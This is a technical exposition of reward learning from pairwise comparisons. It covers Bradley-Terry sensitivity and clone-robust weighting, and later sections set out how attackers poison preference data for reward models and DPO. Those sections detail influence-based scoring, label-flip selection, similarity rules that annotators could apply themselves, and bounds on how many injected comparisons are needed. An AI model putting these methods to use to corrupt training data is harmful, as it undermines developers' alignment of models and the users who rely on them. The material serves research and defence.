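A penalty mostly affects poorly covered directions. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, setting $\lambda = 10$ raises the weak direction's curvature from 2.5 to 12.5 and reduces the predicted shift from 0.2 to 0.04, but barely changes the well-covered direction. If no comparisons link two groups of items, the penalty alone determines the difference between them.

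Short training protects the same directions, but it also prevents the model from learning much about them from honest comparisons. After 100 gradient steps of size 0.0001, a parameter in a direction with curvature 2,500 has almost reached its final value, whereas one in a direction with curvature 2.5 has moved only 2.5% of the way. The new comparison would then shift the second parameter by about 0.005 instead of 0.2.

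### Strong preferences

Even many comparisons can constrain the estimate only weakly if their outcomes are lopsided. At a reward difference of 3, $p(1-p)$ is 0.045, so a comparison adds less than a fifth of the curvature that an evenly matched pair would. At a difference of 5, the fraction is about 1/38. This is why the factor $e^{\kappa}$ appears in the error bound.

The effect on pairs that nobody compared can be surprisingly large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reward differences add up, so $r_i - r_j = (r_i - r_k) + (r_k - r_j)$. A reward difference is the logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, so the odds multiply:

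$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{p_{ik}}{1-p_{ik}} \cdot \frac{p_{kj}}{1-p_{kj}}$$

Solving for $p_{ij}$ gives

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{ik}\,p_{kj}}{p_{ik}\,p_{kj} + (1-p_{ik})(1-p_{kj})}$$

Suppose $p_{kj} = 0.02$, so the odds of $k$ beating $j$ are 1 to 49. If $p_{ik} = 0.99$, the odds of $i$ beating $k$ are 99 to 1, and $p_{ij}$ is $99/(99+49) = 0.67$. Lowering $p_{ik}$ to 0.98 makes the odds 49 to 1, and $p_{ij}$ falls to 0.50. With 100 comparisons of $i$ and $k$, flipping a single vote causes this drop. If every probability were 0.5, flipping a vote would lower $p_{ij}$ only from 0.50 to 0.49.

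Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this sensitivity through the derivative

$$\frac{\partial p_{ij}}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{p_{kj}(1-p_{kj})}{\left(p_{ik}\,p_{kj} + (1-p_{ik})(1-p_{kj})\right)^2}$$

which is about 22 at $p_{ik} = 0.99$ and $p_{kj} = 0.02$. Their formula for the size of the sensitive region implies that if both probabilities were uniformly random, the slope would exceed 2 in 7.4% of cases and exceed 10 in 0.3%. The problem is therefore rare unless strong preferences are common.

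To test whether trained language models show the effect, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In the data, the first animal was preferred to the second 99% of the time and never compared with the third. They varied the preference for the second over the third from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, trained with three random seeds, and estimated each learned preference from 200 questions. The learned preferences sometimes jumped from near 0 to near 1 after a small change in the data. Zephyr-7B behaved similarly. The changes were more gradual when the first animal was preferred to the second 50% of the time instead of 99%.

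This supports the general concern but not the exact formula. Under the formula, the preference for the first animal over the third should rise from 0 to 0.84 in the first 0.05 step and change little after that. Some of the jumps occurred elsewhere, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to existing biases in the language models and optimisation difficulties.

The share of strong preferences varies between reward models. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two public reward models on 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward assigned 57% of the pairs a probability below 0.1 or at least 0.9. A smaller model from OpenAssistant did so for 18%.

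They also reworded one refusal of a harmful request and scored it with the Nvidia model. The rewording lowered the refusal's reward by about 3.3. The probability of preferring the refusal to one harmful answer fell only from 0.9993 to 0.9820, but against a different harmful answer it fell from 0.9526 to 0.4378, which reversed the preference. A large change in reward can therefore barely change a probability near 1. The training data stayed the same, so the example doesn't show that altering a few training comparisons would produce such a change.

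A penalty reduces sensitivity by pulling probabilities away from 0 and 1. In the three-item example with 100 comparisons per pair, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ on the item rewards lowers the initial $p_{ij}$ from 0.67 to 0.57, so the flipped vote moves it by 7 percentage points instead of 17. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the same penalty would have almost no effect, but an attacker would need to flip 100 votes instead of one. More data therefore reduces the effect of each vote but not of flipping a fixed share of them.

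Short training can also keep fitted probabilities away from the extremes, because the residuals shrink as the model becomes more confident. But Xu and Kankanhalli trained for only one pass through the data and still saw abrupt jumps. They argue that developers must choose between faithfully representing strong preferences and robustness to small changes. They suggest the sensitivity may be acceptable in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, but a general-purpose model may need weaker preferences. They also show that models of rankings over three or more outputs have smaller sensitive regions, although these rankings cost more to collect.

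## Can honest additional data change the learned reward?

Yes, honest data can systematically change the learned reward if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The estimate is then a compromise between pairs, and new comparisons can shift it by changing each pair's share of the data. If preferences do follow the model, honest comparisons only reduce the random error around a fixed answer.

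The gradient shows the difference. Suppose someone adds $n$ comparisons of A and B, A wins a share $q$ of them, and the current fit gives A a probability $p$ of winning. The residuals are $1-p$ for each win by A and $p$ for each win by B, so the net push on the reward difference is

$$nq(1-p) - n(1-q)p = n(q-p)$$

This is zero if the fit already reproduces the pair's win rate. Otherwise it grows with $n$, even though every annotator answered honestly.

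### When the Bradley-Terry model holds

Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The odds are 11 to 9 and 9 to 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model A must beat C with odds of 11 to 1, or 92% of the time. If people do prefer A to C that often, the fitted difference between A and B approaches $\log(11/9) = 0.20$ as data accumulate, whichever pairs people compare most often. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that if the model can express the true preferences, minimising the expected loss recovers them for every pair that annotators compare.

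Additional comparisons still reduce noise. With two items, the standard error of the fitted difference is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, which is 0.20 for 100 comparisons and 0.02 for 10,000. An item that people prefer 55% of the time loses the majority in about 13% of samples of 100, but in fewer than 0.1% of samples of 1,000. A second honest batch can therefore reverse the order of two items even when the model is correct, but this becomes rare as the dataset grows.

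The benefit of more data also grows slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) bound the true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons, assuming that the true rewards of possible outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. If nothing limits how far the policy can move and every output is a possible answer to every prompt, the average gain is at most $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2M)}$, which is $4.5s$ for 10,000 comparisons and $5.4s$ for a million. They also trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. A curve of the same square-root-of-logarithm form fitted the results well.

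### A three-item example

Now suppose A beats C only 60% of the time instead of 92%, while A still beats B 55% of the time and B still beats C 90% of the time. The majority in every pair still agrees with the order A, B, C, but no three rewards can reproduce all three win rates. With 100 comparisons per pair, A has 115 wins, B has 135 and C has 50. The unpenalised fit puts B's reward 0.29 above A's and gives B a 57% chance of beating A, although A won 55 of their 100 comparisons.

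The data contain conflicting evidence about A and B. Their direct comparisons put A ahead by 0.20, but their records against C put B ahead by $\log 9 - \log 1.5 = 1.79$. The fit produces a single difference, and the weight of each piece of evidence depends on the number of comparisons in each pair. The table shows the effect of comparing A and B more often, with A still winning 55% of the time.

| A–B comparisons (100 for each other pair) | Total wins for A | Total wins for B | Fitted reward of A minus B |
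|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 115 | 135 | −0.29 |
| 200 | 170 | 180 | −0.08 |
| 300 | 225 | 225 | 0 |
| 500 | 335 | 315 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 610 | 540 | 0.14 |

Tripling the number of A–B comparisons produces a tie, and adding any more puts A first. As their number grows, the difference approaches 0.20, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A company would produce the same shift by spending more of its annotation budget on the closest pair, which seems a sensible way to resolve close calls.

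Comparisons with C have the opposite effect. Tripling the B–C comparisons at the same 90% rate raises B's lead over A from 0.29 to 0.48, and tripling the A–C comparisons at 60% raises it to 0.43. Neither batch includes a comparison between A and B.

Annotators with perfectly consistent tastes could produce these win rates. Suppose 45% of people rank the items A, B, C, 40% rank them B, C, A, 10% rank them A, C, B, and 5% rank them B, A, C. Then 55% put A first, but 40% put it last, whereas only 10% put B last. Favouring B is therefore not obviously wrong, but the fitted ranking shouldn't depend on how many comparisons the company happened to order for each pair.

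Even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a linear reward may not be able to express them. Suppose the only feature is an answer's length, which increases by one unit from short to medium and again from medium to long. The true reward rises by 1 between short and medium answers but doesn't change between medium and long ones. Fitting only short–medium comparisons gives a weight of 1, and fitting only medium–long comparisons gives 0. An equal mix gives 0.47, and a mix with three times as many short–medium comparisons as medium–long ones gives 0.72.

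### The Borda count

In the example with equal numbers of comparisons, the fit ranked the items by total wins. This holds in general. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one item's reward to zero gives

$$\sum_y P_{\text{data}}(x \succ y) = \lambda r(x) + \sum_y \sigma(r(x) - r(y))$$

where every pair has equal weight. The left side is the item's observed win rate summed over its opponents. The right side increases with $r(x)$, so an item with a higher total must have a higher reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* derives this equation and credits Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with noticing in 2023 that the two rankings agree.

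This ranking matches the Borda count's, a voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. With 100 voters who have the tastes described above, A gets 115 points, B 135 and C 50, the same as the win totals in the example. A loses to B although 55 of the 100 voters rank A first.

When some pairs are compared more often than others, each term in the sums is multiplied by that pair's count, and total wins may no longer give the right order. An item can collect many wins just because people often compared it with weak opponents. The fit accounts for opponents' strength, but only as well as the Bradley-Terry model describes it.

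Honest data also can't determine the average reward when annotators' preferences differ. Suppose half the annotators give B a reward 6.91 higher than A's, and the other half give A a reward 0.69 higher than B's. B's average reward is then 3.11 higher than A's, and A wins a third of the comparisons. A would win the same share if every annotator gave B a reward only 0.69 higher. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* uses pairs of populations like these to prove that no method can reliably recover the average from win rates, however many comparisons it has.

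### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee and colleagues make the idea of a compromise precise. If people compared items $i$ and $j$ $n_{ij}$ times, $i$ won a share $q_{ij}$, and the model predicts $p_{ij}$, then the loss without a penalty equals a constant plus

$$\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left(q_{ij}\log\frac{q_{ij}}{p_{ij}} + (1-q_{ij})\log\frac{1-q_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the predicted probability matches the observed one and is zero only when the two are equal. The fit minimises the weighted total, so a large misfit on a rarely compared pair may add less to that total than a small misfit on a common one. More comparisons in the same proportions bring the estimate closer to a fixed target.

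One experiment used two sets of artificial preferences among 16 items. One set followed the Bradley-Terry model and the other deliberately violated it, but both had the same closest Bradley-Terry rewards. As small neural networks were trained on more comparisons, from 128 up to 131,072, their learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they violated it. The extra data removed much of the sampling error but couldn't remove the error caused by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to preferences that don't follow it.

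They also give a condition under which the model is correct. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected outputs come independently from two distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$. When a pair contains $y$ and $y'$, the probability that $y$ is the preferred one is then

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y)\,p_-(y') + p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}$$

which is a Bradley-Terry model with reward $r(y) = \log(p_+(y)/p_-(y))$. A developer who edits bad answers to produce good ones breaks this independence, because each preferred answer then depends on the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong dependence of this kind as a warning that the model may be wrong. It isn't proof, since dependent pairs can still have Bradley-Terry win rates, and they concede that testing for independence is difficult with real text.

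Real datasets also yield different rewards. Pukdee and colleagues fitted a linear reward to frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets, and tested all four rewards on the same general-purpose comparisons. Accuracy was 74.0% for HH-RLHF, 74.8% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 78.4% for SHP and 82.2% for UltraFeedback. The first two datasets emphasise safety, and the test prompts came from UltraFeedback. They attribute the gaps partly to how well each dataset covers the feature differences that matter in the test. But the datasets differ in many ways, so the results do not show how much a wrong model contributes to the gaps.

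### Near-duplicate outputs

Adding near-duplicate items changes the mix of pairs, even if no one chooses to collect more data on a particular pair. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of C to the three-item example and collects 100 comparisons for each new pair. The copy has the same record as C, so the fit gives it the same reward. This affects A and B as if each had been compared with C twice as often, and B's lead over A rises from 0.29 to 0.58. Adding more models to a public ranking can shift the existing scores in a similar way.

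*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* attributes such imbalances to adversaries as well as accidental repetition. Its authors adapt a requirement from voting theory called independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Two outputs are approximate clones if their feature vectors are close together. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every set of outputs and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\epsilon > 0$ such that adding an output within $\epsilon$ of an existing one

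- changes the reward of every existing output by at most $\delta$, and
- gives the new output a reward within $\delta$ of its near-copy's.

The requirement applies only when the observed win rates equal those of the whole population. With less data, extra comparisons of a copy provide information about the original, so the rewards may reasonably change.

The proof that the standard penalised estimate fails this requirement uses three items and three types of annotator, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% and C beats A 55%. If each item also gets half a win against itself, the summed win rates are 1.59 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.41 for C, so A has the highest reward. Adding an exact copy of C raises A's total by 0.45 and B's by 0.64, so B then leads by 2.14 to 2.04. The copy is at distance zero from C, so making $\epsilon$ smaller can't prevent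 the change.

Merging exact copies before fitting would solve the problem for copies like this one. It wouldn't work for paraphrases, because any rule for merging outputs within a certain distance could make the reward jump between outputs just inside and just outside that distance.

### Weighting outputs by how unusual they are

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who wrote *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving each output a weight $w(x)$ equal to the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the dataset. The weighted estimate minimises

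$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,P_{\text{data}}(x \succ y)\log\sigma(r(x)-r(y)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

For example, three outputs at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output at (0.9,1) gives the two similar outputs a combined weight of 0.42, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. In the earlier example, C and its copy would share C's original weight, and B's lead over A would stay at 0.29 without a penalty.

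This estimate is provably robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes at a bounded rate as the features change. The rewards then shift by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. But the constant in the proof grows as the penalty or the smallest weight shrinks, so the guarantee may be weak for a large dataset with many similar outputs.

This objective also depends only on each pair's win rate, not on the number of comparisons behind it. Tripling the A–B comparisons at the same 55% rate would therefore leave the estimate unchanged. The theory assumes enough comparisons of every pair to measure these rates accurately, but developers often compare each generated answer only once. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first so that each group has more comparisons.

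Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the altered one added restaurants as a fourth topic, a near-copy of food. Under the standard fit, this addition caused the switch from romance to art mentioned earlier, but under the weighted fit the average reward of each topic stayed about the same. The result held for two definitions of the space of possible outputs. The experiment covers only one question and uses simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary answers may not divide so sharply by topic. They leave open how common such near-copies are in real datasets.

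*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) offers an alternative to their weights. It develops a general framework for sharing weight among similar items, which could also be applied to benchmark tasks and political questionnaires.

One objection to down-weighting near-duplicates is that they can carry real information about what people encounter. If users often ask about restaurants, a dataset with many restaurant answers reflects that demand, and down-weighting them could make the reward less accurate where people use it most. Procaccia and colleagues do not answer this objection directly. They argue that a near-copy reveals little new about annotators' preferences, which is a different question from how often people encounter such answers. Their estimate approximates a fit that weights every possible output equally, so it deliberately ignores how common each kind of output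 is. This seems reasonable when the copies merely reflect the habits of the language model that wrote the answers, but harder to justify when they reflect what users ask for.

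## Which gradient quantities would an attacker target?

An attacker who can add one comparison gains most if the current model gives the planted verdict a low probability and the comparison pushes the reward towards the attacker's goal in a direction that the existing data barely constrain. The product of the residual and $\nabla U^\top H^{-1} z$ combines these factors, where $U$ measures how well the fitted reward serves the attacker. Computing it requires much of the training data and takes too much computation for a large network. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a simple rule based on similarity to the target often did about as well.

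### The two-level problem

Let $D'$ be any dataset the attacker could produce from the original one. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D'}\ U(\hat{w}(D')) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w}(D') = \arg\min_w L(w; D')$$

The attacker chooses $D'$ but cares about $U$, which depends on the data only through the developer's fit. Trying every choice is infeasible, because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten labels out of a thousand, and each needs its own fit.

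Nika and colleagues look for the smallest number of added comparisons that will bring the learned policy within a given distance of a target policy. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, do the same for label flips. They note that even deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) classes data poisoning as machine teaching, the search for a training set that leads a learner to a chosen model.

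The usual simplification replaces the inner fit with the condition that the gradient of its loss is zero. When the loss is convex, this condition holds only at the minimum, so the replacement is exact. Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu derived attacks on linear and logistic regression this way in 2015. Koh and Liang later showed that for continuous changes to the data, such attacks are equivalent to attacks that use influence functions.

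### The score of a candidate comparison

A candidate comparison with a small weight $\varepsilon$ in the loss moves the estimate at the rate $H^{-1}z(1-p)$, its influence. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition gives this rate even though no formula gives the estimate itself, a step known as implicit differentiation. The chain rule then gives the candidate's value to the attacker:

$$\frac{dU}{d\varepsilon} = (1-p)\,\nabla U^\top H^{-1} z$$

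The residual $1-p$ measures how strongly the candidate disagrees with the current fit. The rest is easier to read along the eigenvectors of $H$. If $h_k$ is the curvature along eigenvector $k$, and $u_k$ and $z_k$ are the components of $\nabla U$ and $z$, then

$$\nabla U^\top H^{-1} z = \sum_k \frac{u_k z_k}{h_k}$$

The product $u_k z_k$ is positive when the candidate would shift the reward model the way the attacker wants. Dividing by $h_k$ gives more weight to directions where the existing data provide little support. A small component in a poorly supported direction can therefore outweigh a large one in a well-supported direction.

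Koh and Liang saw both effects when they attacked an image classifier. They fitted only the last layer of a network to 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, then used the derivative of influence to alter training pictures imperceptibly. They attacked each of 591 test pictures separately, and altering a single training picture changed the prediction for 335 of them. The alterations moved the training picture's features in directions with little variation in the training data. Altering ambiguous or mislabelled pictures was effective because the model had given their labels a low probability.

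A developer can use the same formula for defence. Min and colleagues replace $U$ with the loss on a small set of trusted comparisons and look for training records that increase that loss.

### When the largest gradient is not the most damaging

Suppose a reward has two features, an answer's length and the number of sources it cites. In 400 comparisons, the answers differ only by one unit of length, and annotators prefer the shorter one 300 times. In another 20, the answers differ only by one source, and annotators split evenly. The fitted weights are $-\log 3 = -1.10$ for length and 0 for sources. The Hessian is diagonal, with a curvature of $400 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 75$ for length and $20 \times 0.25 = 5$ for sources.

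The attacker wants to promote an answer that is one unit longer than its rival and cites one more source. $U$ is the reward difference between the two answers, so $\nabla U = (1, 1)$. The table compares three candidate injections.

| Feature difference (length, sources) | Residual | Size of gradient, $(1-p)\lvert z\rvert$ | Alignment, $(1-p)\nabla U \cdot z$ | Score | Exact change in $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
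| (2, −1) | 0.9 | 2.01 | 0.9 | −0.156 | −0.153 |
| (2, 0) | 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.8 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.095 |

The comparison with the largest gradient works against the attacker, even though its alignment is positive. This comparison pushes the length weight up and the sources weight down, and the sources weight moves much more easily. The comparison with the smallest gradient does the most damage, about four times as much as (2, 0).

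The attacker needs to compute $H^{-1}\nabla U$ only once. Here the vector is (0.013, 0.2), and each candidate's score is its residual times the dot product of $z$ with this vector. The best direction is almost entirely along the sources feature, although the attacker cares equally about both features.

Ranking candidates without the Hessian is correct if the developer takes a single small gradient step on the candidate instead of refitting. $U$ then changes in proportion to the alignment column, and (2, 0) becomes the most damaging candidate. *DPOison-VL* (2026), which studies DPO for models that handle images and text, ranks candidates by how well their gradients align with the gradient of the preference margin that the attacker wants to reduce. Curvature matters more as training approaches convergence, so an attacker also has to guess how long the developer will train.

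### The gradient of a label flip

A label flip replaces $z$ with $-z$ and the residual $1-p$ with $p$. The two residuals sum to 1, so the flip changes the gradient of the loss by exactly $z$, whatever the current parameters are. Yang and colleagues prove this for log-linear DPO, where the change also includes the factor $\beta$, and give a similar result for linear rewards.

To first order, a flip changes $U$ by $-\nabla U^\top H^{-1}z$, which does not depend on the residual. In the 60–40 example, flipping one win for A lowers the fitted difference by about $1/24 = 0.0417$, of which 0.0167 comes from removing the win for A and 0.0250 from adding a win for B. The exact change is 0.0415.

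If the attacker has a particular target parameter in mind, the gradient of the original loss at that target is more useful. The target becomes the new estimate if the altered records cancel this gradient exactly, which can be checked without inverting the Hessian. Suppose the attacker in the two-feature example wants to raise the sources weight from 0 to $\log(11/9) = 0.20$. At that value, the gradient for the sources weight is $20 \times 0.55 - 10 = 1$. Flipping one comparison cancels it by changing the record from 10–10 to 11–9. With thousands of features, the hard part is finding existing comparisons whose feature differences add up to the required vector.

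### Promoting or demoting an outcome

Wu and colleagues study attackers who can flip at most $B$ labels. In a promotion attack on a single outcome $c$, the attacker wants to maximise

$$F = \Pr_x\left[r(c) \geq r(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a random outcome from some population. With several targets, the objective is the sum of these probabilities. A demotion attack tries to push the target down instead. Since the attacker can't examine the whole population, the method uses the share of $N$ sampled outcomes that the target matches or beats.

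This share changes only when the target overtakes another outcome, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Wu and colleagues replace it with the target's reward minus the average reward in the sample:

$$U = r(c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r(x_i)$$

For a linear reward, $\nabla U$ is the target's feature vector minus the average feature vector of the other outcomes. The smooth objective $U$ isn't always higher for the better attack. Suppose the target has a reward of 0 and there are three other outcomes. If their rewards are all −0.1, the target beats all three and $U$ is 0.1. If their rewards are 1, 1 and −5, the target beats only one, but $U$ is 1.

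Discrete labels are another obstacle to using gradients, so the method allows fractional labels during the calculation. For example, a label can count as 30% of one verdict and 70% of the other. The method computes the derivative of $U$ with respect to each label, takes a step, and limits each label to the range from 0 to 1. It then flips the $B$ labels with the largest proposed changes. The loss is linear in the label, so each derivative has the same form as the flip score above. For a neural reward, the gradient of the reward difference replaces $z$.

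The attacker also doesn't know which random starting point the developer will use, so Wu and colleagues repeat the calculation with several randomly initialised networks and average the proposed changes before choosing which labels to flip. In simulated robot tasks, this worked far better than starting from one pretrained network, which had almost no success. The pretrained version did better for a linear model of product ratings. This fits the theory, since a linear model has a single minimum and the attacker therefore has little reason to average over starting points. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) addresses the same problem in image classifiers by restarting the inner network every few iterations, which helped the poisoned data remain effective when the model was retrained from scratch.

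### The cost of inverting the Hessian

According to Koh and Liang, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $nd^2 + d^3$ operations for $n$ comparisons and $d$ parameters. With 15,000 comparisons and a last layer of 4,096 weights, this is about $3 \times 10^{11}$ operations, which a modern computer can easily do. Min and colleagues' reward model has 42 million trained parameters, so the $d^3$ term alone is about $7 \times 10^{22}$.

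An attacker can avoid forming $H$ by solving $Hs = \nabla U$ step by step, using only products of $H$ with vectors, but every exact product requires a pass through the data. When Wu and colleagues tried this, one attack took about 5 hours on 4,500 comparisons of product reviews and about 12 hours on Atari games. They report that it was either very slow or ineffective.

Approximations of $H$ can make the calculation feasible for language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* uses EK-FAC, which represents the curvature for each weight matrix through two much smaller matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the exact curvature has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, whereas the two small matrices have 34 million in total. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) estimates that for the matrices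 in a model's feed-forward layers, EK-FAC still needs extra storage about 5.25 times the size of the weights. Some researchers shrink the dataset instead. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applies influence to a Bradley-Terry reward model for text summaries, but keeps only about 8,500 short examples and discards the original posts.

Other methods avoid inverting the Hessian. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) replaces the full inner fit with a limited number of training steps and differentiates through them. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) adds the inner problem to the attacker's objective as a penalty. Both require only first derivatives and Hessian-vector products, though the attacker still has to simulate training.

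### Similarity instead of gradients

Wu and colleagues' other class of methods chooses which comparisons to flip by their distance to the target, without simulating training. A promotion attack flips the $B$ comparisons whose rejected outputs are closest to the target, and a demotion attack flips the $B$ whose preferred outputs are closest. The distance can be between feature vectors, embeddings from a trained reward model, or rewards. With several targets, the method uses the distance to the nearest one.

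A short calculation shows why this can stand in for the gradient score when the reward is linear. Flipping a comparison makes the rejected output the preferred one. If that output resembles the target and its opponent is fairly typical, the new feature difference is close to the target's features minus the average, which is $\nabla U$. The flip then changes $U$ by about

$$\nabla U^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla U$$

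This quantity is positive for every invertible Hessian of a convex loss, so the attacker can be fairly confident of the effect's direction without knowing $H$. In the two-feature example, it is $1/75 + 1/5 \approx 0.213$.

The rule can also select flips that have almost no effect, because the feature difference is close to zero when both outputs resemble the target. The rule also doesn't account for curvature, so it may select comparisons that differ mainly in features the data already covers well.

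Similarity-based methods work especially well when a dataset contains many near-identical outputs, because the attacker can flip several comparisons that push in almost the same direction. Wu and colleagues give this as a key reason their attacks on a safety dataset needed so few flips. In their other experiments, neither class of method was always better. Gradient-based methods did better at promoting outcomes in the robot tasks, while similarity-based methods did better on product ratings with a neural reward model and on most attempts to demote outcomes in Atari games. For the 7-billion-parameter language model, they tested only similarity-based methods because the gradient-based ones were too computationally demanding.

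### The sample-complexity theorem

Using a sample of outcomes could in principle mislead the attacker, because flips that work on the sample might not work on the wider population. Wu and colleagues bound this risk. Let $\hat{F}$ be the share of sampled outcomes that the target matches or beats, and suppose the reward functions form a vector space of dimension $d$. If

$$N > \frac{64}{\epsilon^2}\left(2(d+1)\ln\frac{12}{\epsilon} + \ln\frac{4}{\gamma}\right)$$

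then with probability at least $1-\gamma$, the maximum of $\hat{F}$ over all permitted flips is at least the maximum of $F$ minus $\epsilon$. As stated, this only compares the two maxima. The learning theorem used in the proof supports a more useful conclusion, that the flips which do best on the sample come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible result on the population.

The required sample grows only polynomially with $d$ and $1/\epsilon$, but it is still large. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a reward with 20 features needs about 1.3 million sampled outcomes, and one with 4,096 features needs about 251 million. Even at $\epsilon = 1$, where the theorem guarantees nothing, a reward with 20 features needs about 7,000. The robot experiments used 1,250 pairs of trajectories for training, so the theorem is little help in predicting how well those attacks should generalise.

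The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. The best permitted set of flips might barely move the target, and the theorem doesn't establish how large $B$ must be. It assumes that the attacker finds the flips that maximise $\hat{F}$, but the gradient method optimises a smooth substitute over fractional labels, and the similarity method doesn't optimise at all. The vector-space assumption suits linear rewards but not neural networks of a fixed size, since the sum of two such networks is generally a function that neither architecture can represent.

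### What the attacker has to know

The quantities in this section require different amounts of information. The table assumes a linear reward with known features.

| Quantity | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Residual of a candidate | The fitted reward difference between its two outputs |
| $\nabla U$ for a promotion attack | The features of the target and of a sample of other outcomes |
| Hessian | The feature differences of all existing comparisons, their fitted probabilities and the penalty |
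| Gradient of the loss at a target parameter | All existing feature differences and verdicts, and the penalty |
| Distance to the target | The compared outputs, which one won, and some measure of similarity |

For a neural reward, the attacker also needs the model's parameters, or a substitute model with similar gradients. An attacker who hasn't seen the verdicts can still identify directions with weak support, because the upper bound on curvature, $n\mu/4 + \lambda$, depends only on which pairs annotators compared and on the penalty.

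Nika and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the environment. Wu and colleagues test weaker assumptions. In the robot tasks, gradient attacks computed on a smaller network than the developer's worked about as well as those computed on the same architecture. When the attacker could see and alter only part of the dataset, success fell fairly slowly as that part shrank.

A single annotator who sees only one batch of comparisons usually can't calculate the Hessian, but can recognise an answer that resembles the target by reading it. Wu and colleagues consider the similarity rule a particular concern in practice because annotators could apply it themselves.

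## How many injected comparisons reach a chosen reward?

For a linear reward, the number of injected comparisons needed depends on the gradient of the loss on the clean data at the attacker's target parameter. In the 60–40 example, replacing A's lead of 0.405 with an equally large lead for B takes 50 ordinary wins for B. An attacker who can choose the feature differences freely can do it with 30 comparisons but no fewer. The number usually grows in proportion to the amount of clean data, but it can stay fixed if the attacker only changes the weight of a feature that the clean data barely cover.

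### The stationarity condition

Call the target parameter $w^*$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the existing loss there, including the penalty. If $g$ is zero, the fit already returns $w^*$. Otherwise the injected comparisons have to cancel it. Each one contributes $-(1-p_j)z_j$ to the gradient, so $N$ of them make $w^*$ the new estimate exactly when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}(1-p_j)\,z_j = g, \qquad p_j = \sigma(w^*\cdot z_j)$$

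This stationarity condition is exact for any number of comparisons, unlike the influence formula, because it uses the residuals at the target instead of extrapolating from the current estimate.

Now take the inner product of both sides with $w^*$. Writing $u_j = w^* \cdot z_j$ for the reward difference that the target assigns to comparison $j$, the residual is $1/(1+e^{u_j})$, and so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{u_j}{1+e^{u_j}} = w^*\cdot g$$

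The function $u/(1+e^u)$ has a maximum. Its derivative is zero when $e^u(u-1) = 1$, which happens at $u = 1.2785$, and its value there is $u - 1 = 0.2785$. No comparison can contribute more than that to the sum, which gives a lower bound:

$$N \geq \frac{w^*\cdot g}{0.2785}$$

The cap exists because a longer feature difference also makes the planted verdict more probable under the target reward, which shrinks the residual. At the maximum, the target model gives the planted verdict a probability of 78%. A verdict that the target model considers nearly certain does little to hold the fit at the target reward.

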